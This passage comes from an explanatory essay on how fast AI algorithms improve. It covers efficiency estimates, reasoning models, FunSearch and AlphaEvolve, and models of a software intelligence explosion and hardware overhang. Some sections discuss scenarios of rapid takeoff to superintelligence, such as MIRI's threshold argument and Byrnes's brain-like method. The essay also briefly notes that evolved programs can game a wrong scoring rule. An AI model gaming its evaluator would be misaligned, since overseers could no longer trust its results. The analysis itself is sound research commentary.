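|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Public recipes and text, small models, easy tests | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Changes to design and scaling since the LSTM, extrapolated | 2.1-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined test scores of leading models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
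| MIRI | Least compute to reach a level others have reached | 16- to 60-fold |

Most of the spread reflects what the researchers chose to count. The highest rates describe *catch-up*, meaning how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls, which can be much faster than the progress of the best model. One reason is *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. This reduces the compute needed to reproduce an old ability but doesn't help anyone reach a new one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. Such calculations usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

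Records are also sensitive to chance. GPT-5 came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is an efficiency gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million-fold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI infers a more believable rate of 2- to 5-fold a year from this longer comparison.

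Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months: the historical fit to prediction error, a guess by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The price of running a model and the compute needed to train it can fall for different reasons, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks.

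In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Ho gave a personal best guess that efficiency was improving 10-fold a year, counting every stage of training, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The sources of this improvement matter more than its rate for judging whether progress comes in leaps. Gains from distillation and better filtering would suggest continued gradual search, while gains from one scale-dependent design would mean that the field was still benefiting from an old leap.

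### Were reasoning models a jump?

The most likely candidate for a leap since the transformer is the *reasoning model*. Developers give a trained language model problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out long chains of intermediate steps, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, a preview of o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises an estimate that reasoning models were as large an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. On tests of mathematics and graduate-level science, the early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute.

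A tenfold gain equals a little over two years of progress at 3-fold a year, or one year at 10-fold. AI Impacts would not call either substantial. Reasoning models also use much more compute for each answer, which partly offsets the compute they save in training.

The general ability of leading models began improving faster in 2024, but the timing doesn't fit well with reasoning models as the cause. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to these models' abilities and found that the slope increased by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. Epoch AI puts the speed-up at about 90 percent on its published index. The April break came five months before o1, so reasoning models can't be the whole cause unless the date is wrong, which is possible with so few leading models in the data. Every model that set a new record between October 2024 and the end of the study was a reasoning model.

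The method also falsely detected acceleration in, on average, 38 percent of simulated histories that had none. The research group METR found a similar change in the length of software tasks that models can complete, with the doubling time falling from seven months to about four. This gives some support for an acceleration, though the two measures cover many of the same models.

The index then kept rising at roughly the new rate, whereas after a single jump it would have returned to its old slope. GPT-5 scored about 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a gain of about 15 points a year, which is close to the pace Epoch AI had found after the break. Image recognition similarly improved faster for several years after AlexNet. Reinforcement learning gave developers another stage of training to enlarge and another kind of data to collect, and they have been doing both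 since.

It is also unclear whether the method was long overdue. Ho argues in Epoch AI's newsletter that training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct chain of steps only if the model sometimes produces one, and ordinary training first had to make models good enough to do that. The idea spread quickly. Within months of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model, apparently trained with less compute.

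## 2023–2026: AI systems that search for better algorithms

The reasoning models of 2024 learned from problems whose answers a program could check. Automatic checking also lets a language model search for better algorithms, because a computer can run every program the model writes and keep the best ones. If most algorithmic progress comes from many small trials, AI could take over much of the work of finding better algorithms.

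### FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a system built at Google DeepMind. The user supplies an *evaluator*, which is a program that scores solutions, and a simple working program with one crucial function for FunSearch to improve. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring short ones with high scores.
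2. It shows both to a language model, the weaker one first, and asks for the next version.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it. Versions that crash, run too long or give invalid answers go no further.
4. The rest go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

The database consists of separate "islands" that evolve independently. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. This keeps the search from getting stuck on one mediocre idea.

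FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*, which are sets of points with no three in a line. In this case, each point is described by eight numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and lines may wrap around the edges. The aim is to find the largest possible cap set, but there are 6,561 points and far too many possible sets to check them all. FunSearch evolved a function that ranks the points, and a fixed routine added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. This produced a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

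Only 4 of 140 runs found the larger set. At that rate, a team doing ten runs would have had about a one in four chance of finding it. The results took on the order of a million samples from the language model, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one.

This looks like strong support for the search view, but a related result from the same work is more mixed. Mathematicians also want to know how quickly the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions rises. The best lower bound on this growth rate was 2.2180, and FunSearch raised it to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates in the same way. They restricted the search to the much smaller range of sets with this symmetry, and the bound rose to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total improvement came after people drew an insight from the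 search's first result.

FunSearch also improved a practical method for *bin packing*, in which a computer must put each item into a container as it arrives. The common "best fit" rule chooses the fullest container with enough room. On one set of simulated problems with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79 percent more containers than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.03 percent more. The new rule mostly avoids leaving gaps too small for any later item.

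### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) described a more general successor, also from Google DeepMind. AlphaEvolve keeps the same cycle but asks the language model to edit existing code, and the edits can change any part of a program. A fast model proposes most of the edits, and a slower, stronger one occasionally proposes better ones. The system runs new programs on easy tests first, so that it doesn't waste much computing on bad ones.

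| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one function, up to 20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Time to test one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many chips at once |
| Benefit from a stronger model | none | clear |

The most widely reported result was AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. For 56 years, nobody had found a method for this case that took fewer than 49 and also worked on larger matrices. The new method saves only 2 percent over Strassen's, and AlphaEvolve found it by making 15 successive changes to a standard search program.

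Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent. Most of the published gains are small. For example, AlphaEvolve raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, counted thirteen mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had succeeded on, compared with four for FunSearch.

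Google has used some of the results in its own systems. A scheduling rule of a few lines recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing power, which would otherwise sit idle. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the model that AlphaEvolve itself runs on, by 23 percent. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent and took days instead of several months of engineers' work. (The public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks instead of months.)

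This was an early but weak case of AI improving the software that produces AI. Halving training time takes about 69 savings of 1 percent, so if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, one such saving equals three or four days of ordinary progress.

### Successors in 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. It had also found a better rule for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, in two days instead of months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google DeepMind selected these successes and gave no failure rate. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) had announced limited access for Google's cloud customers, and the system became generally available in July 2026, according to an update to their post.

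Other groups have made the search much cheaper. A common test is to pack circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve had raised one record on this test from 2.6340 to 2.6358. According to *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026), a system called ShinkaEvolve matched that result with orders of magnitude fewer trials by choosing more carefully which programs to vary and rejecting proposals too similar to earlier ones. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a free system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (September 2026) claimed ten circle-packing records for $28, using a single script that asks a language model for one change at a time.

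A search system that stores only programs and their scores can lose a good idea whose first version works badly. *SeaEvo* (2026) therefore also stores written descriptions of strategies and evolves them along with the code.

People still choose the problem and usually write the evaluator, which can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A wrong scoring rule produces programs that score well but are useless. These systems can't yet search where no quick automatic score exists, as with most questions about which research direction to take.

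### Small gains in public

The NanoGPT speedrun publicly records the same kind of progress, made mostly by people. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting program took 45 minutes in May 2024. By January 2025, about twenty records had brought the time below 3 minutes, a fifteenfold gain, or almost four doublings. No single record cut the time by more than about a third.

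One of the records came from Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's connections, which cut the time from about 31 minutes to 25. The Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. So at least one gain from the contest also worked at a much larger scale, and it began as one modest improvement among many.

The contest's design favours the search view. A trial takes a few minutes and costs a few dollars, so contestants can test almost anything. A method that helps only in very large runs would never set a record. Some of the gains came from using the chips more fully rather than from doing less arithmetic.

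### When thinking can replace trials

More intelligence could help a great deal if researchers can predict the results of most tests, but it won't help much without more computing if every new idea has to be tested. In a draft essay, *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, the economist Tom Cunningham argues that the benefit of more intelligence depends on how the results of different choices relate to one another. He pictures the possible designs as a landscape that people can see only where they have already been.

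On a *random* landscape, each design's quality is independent of every other's. After 999 trials, the next design has a one in a thousand chance of being the best so far, no matter who chooses it. Cunningham's examples include plant breeding by simple selection and reading the exact sequence of a genome. On a *rugged* landscape, neighbouring designs have similar quality, but a design's quality doesn't help predict the quality of distant ones. A simple rule for exploring near good results then does about as well as a brilliant one.

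A *regular* landscape has an underlying pattern that connects distant points. Suppose a training program has a thousand possible settings and its error follows an exact U-shaped parabola. Finding the best setting by blind testing would take about 500 trials on average, but three measurements are enough to determine the curve and its lowest point. Cunningham gives protein folding as an example of a regular landscape. Scientific theories reduce the need for trials across whole fields. For example, an engineer can use Newton's mechanics to tell whether a bridge will stand without building it.

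FunSearch's search for cap sets was guided by little understanding of the problem until people noticed a symmetry in its output, which ruled out most of the remaining possibilities. AlphaEvolve used thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch, which also suggests that stronger models can use some of a problem's structure to propose better changes.

AI research seems to contain both kinds of problem. Scaling laws are regular enough that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. It is much harder to predict which changes to a network's design will help, and that work fits Hanson's suggestion that cheap hardware speeds up algorithmic progress by allowing more trials. Cunningham does not measure where AI research falls between the two, and his essay is best read as a way of stating the disagreement precisely.

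### AI systems as researchers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly tests how well they can speed up a program that trains a small language model. The best result was about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

That is a rise from 1.6 doublings to 5.7 in eleven months. But the starting program left much room for improvement, and attempts are scored immediately and automatically. AlphaEvolve achieved a 23 percent speedup on code that Google's engineers had already tuned.

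In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index that estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and nobody has independently checked the figures.

Even if this share is right, it need not speed up research by much. If it measures working time and everything Claude leads now takes no time, the other 74 percent still takes as long as before, so research goes 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the pace. A rapidly rising index is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that its pace of progress had not doubled on a sustained basis.

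Kirgis and colleagues tested the less measurable parts of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. A repeat of one case with another company's model had much the same result. Two cases are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on rivals to their own work. Still, the result fits the pattern in the algorithm searches, where AI does best when a program can score each step.

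### The software feedback loop

If AI could eventually do all of this research, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, and they would improve the software further. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether this *software feedback loop* would speed up or die out if hardware stopped improving on the day AI took over the research.

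They begin with a simple model in which a single AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware runs two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still.

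The outcome depends on whether research gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done up to that point. Efficiency *S* then grows with cumulative effort *E* as

$$S \propto E^{\,r}$$

To double *S*, researchers must multiply *E* by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new effort as the last. Meanwhile the number of AI researchers has doubled. If *T* is the time a doubling takes, then

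$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}.$$

When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When *r* is 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer than the last, and when *r* is 1.2, each takes 11 percent less time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| Total gain in efficiency | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 10 months | 5 months | 4 months |
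| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 4.5 years | 10 months | 6 months |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 91 years | 20 months | 8 months |

With *r* at 1.2, the formula gives infinite progress after about nine months. Physical limits would prevent that, so *r* must eventually fall. The early rows are more informative. Even when the loop is dying out, efficiency improves 32-fold in the first ten months. This assumes that AI can already do all AI research. Eth and Davidson compare the 32-fold gain with how much leading systems now improve each year, including the contribution from hardware.

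Nothing in the model requires a leap, so this is the short, unbroken climb described earlier, and gradual search alone could produce it.

### Estimates of *r*

In principle, people can estimate *r* before AI does any research by comparing past efficiency gains with the growth of human research. Eth and Davidson collected these central estimates from work by Epoch AI.

| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
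| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |

The figure for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4 and uses the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort. Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, the median algorithm family improved by 28 percent a year on problems of a billion items, while measures of the computing workforce grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. This estimate depends heavily on problem size, as the survey's figures would give about 2 for a million items and about 0.9 for a thousand.

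Eth and Davidson concluded that *r* was probably between 1 and 4 while hardware was growing, and between 0.5 and 2 if hardware were fixed. About four months later, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gave a median of 1.2 for fixed hardware, with a wider range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought started from the figure for image recognition and adjusted it in steps.

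| Adjustment | *r* after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable, not only cheaper | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after the main training add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| The remaining ideas get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

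Several of these steps are guesses, and small changes in them could reverse the conclusion. The first adjustment doubles *r*, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Since the later adjustments are proportional, leaving it out would halve the final figure from 1.2 to 0.6, and the loop would slow down. Forethought estimates a chance of about 60 percent that progress would at first accelerate, which follows from centring a wide range on 1.2.

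The forecast also needs a starting speed. Forethought imagines replacing every human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that each think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but the median estimate is that software progress would be only 8 times as fast, because experiments would still need compute and many researchers would get in one another's way.

From these assumptions, Forethought gives about a 60 percent chance that software alone would bring more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would bring more than ten years' worth. Three years of progress at the recent pace means roughly a thousandfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts better methods as if they were extra compute.

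Surprisingly little of the central forecast depends on acceleration. If software progress became eight times as fast and simply stayed there, a year would bring eight years of software progress. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so this equals four years of progress overall. An *r* somewhat below 1 could therefore still produce three years in one, if the initial speed-up were large enough. (The ten-year outcome does need acceleration, and room for software to improve about ten billionfold.)

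The weakest number in the forecast may be its estimate of how much algorithms can still improve. Forethought assumes that the first AI to automate research will take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train, while a person learns with about 10<sup>24</sup>. Matching human learning would then be a ten-thousandfold gain. Forethought adds guesses about the gains from better data and from learning rules that no brain could use, and reaches a total between a millionfold and 10<sup>16</sup>-fold.

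### Experiments need compute

If hardware stayed fixed, a growing number of AI researchers would have to share the same chips. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*. Above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, whereas below 1, the scarce input limits output. Suppose that thinking and compute count equally at first, and thinking then grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same.

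| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even a millionfold increase in thinking could at most double output, and the feedback loop would soon stop. Forethought assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 in its model.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily staff and compute can replace each other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They estimated an elasticity of substitution, which is higher the more a company changes its mix of staff and compute when their relative prices change. Their first specification counts all the compute available for research and gives an elasticity of about 2.6. Their second counts how many experiments a company could run near the size of the leading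 models, which grew along with its computing power, and gives an elasticity close to zero. The loop could run under the first result but not the second, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so fixed hardware could still run more experiments each year. AI systems doing the research could also remove bugs before a run, stop bad runs early and extrapolate from small ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Extrapolation works where results follow a regular pattern, but it works less well for design changes whose value depends on scale.

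Past estimates of *r* also come from decades in which hardware kept growing. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found would have been smaller if runs had stayed the same size, so Forethought's discount for fixed hardware may be too small. But the first fully automated researchers would probably begin with very large computers. A scale-dependent method found then would give its full benefit at once, though the benefit would then stop growing.

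Training time is a related obstacle, because if each new generation of AI takes months to train, the loop can complete only a few rounds a year, however fast the researchers think. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold improvement, they could train three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. If the first run took two months and each later run took a third as long as the one before, all the runs together would take three months, so the delay would be limited. The argument fails if software improves too slowly to allow both shorter runs and better models.

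### Research may not parallelise

Epoch AI also objected in July 2026 that research may not parallelise. Shulman and Sandberg had made the same point earlier, arguing that some steps have to be done in order.

Forethought's model allows for this, with a fairly severe penalty. Multiplying the number of researchers by 30 raises effective labour only about 8-fold. Limited compute then halves the number of doublings, so progress is 2.8 times as fast. If the researchers instead think 30 times as fast, only the compute penalty applies, and progress is 5.5 times as fast. The two changes together make progress 15 times as fast, but Forethought chose a more cautious median of 8.

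The same penalty also weakens the later acceleration. In the simple formula, an *r* of 1.2 made each doubling 11 percent shorter than the last. With Forethought's median allowance for parallel work and limited compute, each is only about 3 percent shorter, so the doubling time halves after about twenty doublings instead of six. By then efficiency has improved a millionfold, and *r* may well have dropped below 1. This acceleration is much more gradual than the sudden takeoff people often associate with *r* above 1.

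Supporters of the feedback loop can reply that AI copies share knowledge more easily than people do, so the penalty would be smaller for them than it has been for people. Researchers have not yet been able to test this with thousands of skilled AI workers. Even perfectly coordinated copies would still have to wait for the same experiments.

### Support for the growth assumptions

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that it is a strong claim to say growth will accelerate over a long period, and that defenders of this claim have not supplied the evidence it needs. Good ideas usually become harder to find. Enormous growth in computing power has also brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

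The first point is already part of *r*, which compares how fast ideas get harder with how fast the research force grows. Steady gains per doubling don't rule out acceleration either. If each doubling adds 73 points to a chess program's rating and the doublings come faster, the rating rises faster too. But Thorstad's demand for evidence is still reasonable, because the estimates of *r* come from a few fields in which people, not AI, did the research. The estimate for chess is below 1, and Forethought's range includes values at which the loop fades quickly and values at which it accelerates sharply.

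Eth and Davidson's scenario of three years of progress in one requires a high speed for only a single year, and software may not be near its limits by then. Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger against the older idea of an open-ended intelligence explosion than against this shorter one.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues argued that the feedback loops already operating in AI are not yet strong enough. The modest speed-ups from AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling in pace support this view. These results are also consistent with Eth and Davidson's model, because people still do much of the research and set the pace for the rest. Evidence could still count against the model, since Eth and Davidson expect partly automated research to speed up software progress before full automation. They propose that companies measure the pace of that progress and disclose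 it to trusted outsiders. If companies hand over most of their research to AI and the pace hardly changes, the case for a strong loop will be much weaker.

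## 2023–2026: would a new method find the hardware waiting?

A software feedback loop needs many AI systems doing research at the start. Shulman and Sandberg had expected that if hardware limited when AI arrived, little computing power would be left for extra copies. That is true only if running the AI, rather than training it, takes the most computing power. Today's neural networks take far more computing power to train than to run, so the machines that trained one can run many copies as soon as training ends.

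As an illustration, suppose a developer trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The machines must perform

$$\frac{10^{26}}{8.64\times10^{6}} \approx 1.2\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP per second}.$$

Suppose the finished model needs 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP to produce one *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and each copy produces 10 tokens a second. A copy then uses 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second, and the same machines can run

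$$\frac{1.2\times10^{19}}{2\times10^{13}} \approx 580{,}000\ \text{copies}.$$

The real number would probably be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train.

The number of copies tends to grow with the size of the training run. By a rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, using a model once takes roughly the square root of its training compute. If one use means one token, a model trained with *C* FLOP over *t* seconds leaves room for

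$$N = \frac{C/t}{s\sqrt{C}} = \frac{\sqrt{C}}{s\,t}$$

copies, each producing *s* tokens a second. In the example, that gives about 116,000 copies. A training run 100 times as large would allow ten times as many, although each would cost ten times as much to run.

Other estimates are similar or larger. *Counting AGIs* quotes Tom Davidson's calculation that the machines used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at 10 words a second, with a tenfold increase in each later generation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, projects a million superintelligent copies running at 50 times human speed on 6 percent of a leading company's compute.

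A copy is not the same as a worker, however. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates 7 million digital workers by dividing the number of tokens AI systems process in a day by the number a person processes when reading, thinking and writing. This estimate applies only to tasks AI can already do.

Developers also run many copies of their older models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains why they should use similar amounts of compute for training and for running models. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit for training and 100 for running. If training with ten times as much compute lets it run the model with a tenth as much, users get the same quality for 20 units instead of 101. When training ends, a developer that balances the two can roughly double the number of copies it runs and replace the old model everywhere. Even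 when hardware limits the arrival of a new model, hundreds of thousands of copies can therefore appear at once, but this is a shock only if the new model can do much more than the last.

Reasoning models reduce the number of copies that can run at once. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, pointed out that if developers get better results by using 100 times as much compute per task, they can work on only a hundredth as many tasks. In the example, 580,000 copies become 5,800. By Ord's rough formula, the same improvement would otherwise take about 25 times the training compute. The first human-level systems might then cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers time to study them. But developers can also train the next model to imitate the results of long reasoning, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. That model might then reach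 the same answers with much less compute, so developers could run many copies again.

### A brain-like method on a few chips

A new method might need very little compute, even for training. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicted that language models will never reach general intelligence and that a different method, closer to the brain's, eventually will. He thinks most of his colleagues are wrong to treat language models as a smooth path to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is much better than people at almost everything.

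Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. It has about 100 million similar units, and he considers it a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. The genome that specifies this design is small, so he infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found.

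Byrnes expects training such an AI to take about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Ten Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed could do this in a little over three weeks. The machines in the earlier example could do it in half an hour, if the work could be divided among that many chips. He thinks that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford to train one, and that enough chips would already exist to run hundreds of millions of copies.

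Byrnes also expects very little warning. He thinks going from a method that looks irrelevant to superintelligence would take 30 person-years of research or less, over zero to two years, even without AI improving itself. He argues that language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, so anything that kept it from superintelligence would probably also keep it from doing impressive work. Once it worked, developers could enlarge it, speed it up and copy it. They could also consult some 100,000 existing papers on the brain, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang".

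Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that people could have made years earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, less certainly, nuclear chain reactions. The first two show that people can overlook a simple idea, but neither resembles a problem on which large, well-funded teams have worked for decades. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is closer because its proof may be short even though many capable people have looked for it.

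In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI gave another reason to expect a sudden change: intelligence probably has thresholds. The step from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual, but still too fast for other animals to adapt. Likewise, an AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might be just clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and thousands of smarter and much faster AIs could soon follow.

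The threshold in this argument is the point at which AI can do the research itself, so the argument depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which is uncertain, and not on a missing insight. MIRI supports the argument by noting that a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. That comparison overstates how inefficient AI is to run. If the machines in the earlier example drew 40 megawatts, each of their 580,000 copies would use about 70 watts, less than a person does. The comparison is fairer for training, since a person learns on the same small amount of power.

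### Would weaker versions come first?

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers would first build a worse, less efficient version of the brain-like method, and could make up for its faults with more computing. The commenter therefore expects someone to use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, so that its benefits arrived gradually.

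The commenter uses Go to estimate how much more compute a strongly superhuman level takes than a skilled human level, measuring ability in standard deviations among players. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. AlphaGo Zero gained roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, so closing this gap would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. In practice, the commenter expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near the level of the best humans. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 38,000 times as much.

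How long this takes depends on how many chips the method first works on. If it first works on the world's largest cluster, developers have to build bigger ones, and at the recent growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, a 300-fold increase takes four years. If it first works on ten chips, developers can get 300 times as many almost immediately. The commenter accepts that existing data centres would make this stage faster.

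Another commenter argued that evolution could only have built the brain through small changes that were each useful, so partial versions should be useful too. A third replied that engineers developed the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have a useless machine until they add the last part. The objection is fair because researchers who study the brain are copying a finished design, but it holds only if they can't replace the last part with something cruder.

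Byrnes answered that weaker versions will exist but nobody will notice them, because language models will already do the same things better. He compared language models to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo. The first commenter pointed out that this comparison suggests a different future, because the older programs already played well and AlphaGo overtook them with a great deal of computing power from a rich company.

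Recent AI history also suggests that a new method would benefit more from large clusters than from small ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains in language models came from changes that help more as compute grows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 2.8 million chip-hours for its final training run, compared with 31 million on faster chips for Meta's largest LLaMA 3.1 model. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* reports that DeepSeek's most valuable improvements also worked best at scale. However, researchers found all these methods while trying to make large runs work, so they are weak evidence about a method that nobody has found.

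According to a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, a human lifetime of computation takes about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and costs roughly $200,000, falling to $30,000 within five years. At the higher price, a billion dollars would pay for 5,000 trials. If brain-like learning exists and needs no more compute than a brain, the hardware to run it already exists. But the low cost also lets researchers search for it at full scale, and they are more likely to find imperfect versions along the way.

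### How soon, and how large a jump?

People who doubt that language models can become AGI often conclude that AGI is far away. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes that conclusion. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has already lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. The chance that the wait ends within the next *s* years is then

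$$P = \frac{s}{t+s}.$$

The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years and an even chance within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25 percent chance of something equally important within about five years. Many people who expect language models to be enough for AGI predict it within a similar period.

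The 25 percent figure doesn't depend much on the formula. If such advances came at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 28 percent. The estimate is weaker in assuming that one past interval is a good guide to the next. The essay also doesn't show that the next advance would be the last one needed.

Alexander also thinks a new method would spread faster than the transformer did. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building larger systems, and they now have the computers. He still expects progress to continue at about the same rate, because developers will turn to a new method only when language models stop improving, and the new method will start from where they stopped.

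These two expectations can conflict. If the new method is no better than language models at today's scale, there is no jump. But if it matches them at a much smaller scale and improves faster with compute, running it on existing hardware produces a jump. The formula that compared the LSTM with the transformer also gives the size of this jump. If the old and new methods perform equally well at compute *C*<sub>0</sub>, and *a* and *b* again describe how fast their errors fall, then at compute *C* the old method would need (*C*/*C*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*b*/*a*−1</sup> times as much compute to match the new one. The table converts this into years, assuming hardware and methods together normally bring a tenfold gain each year.

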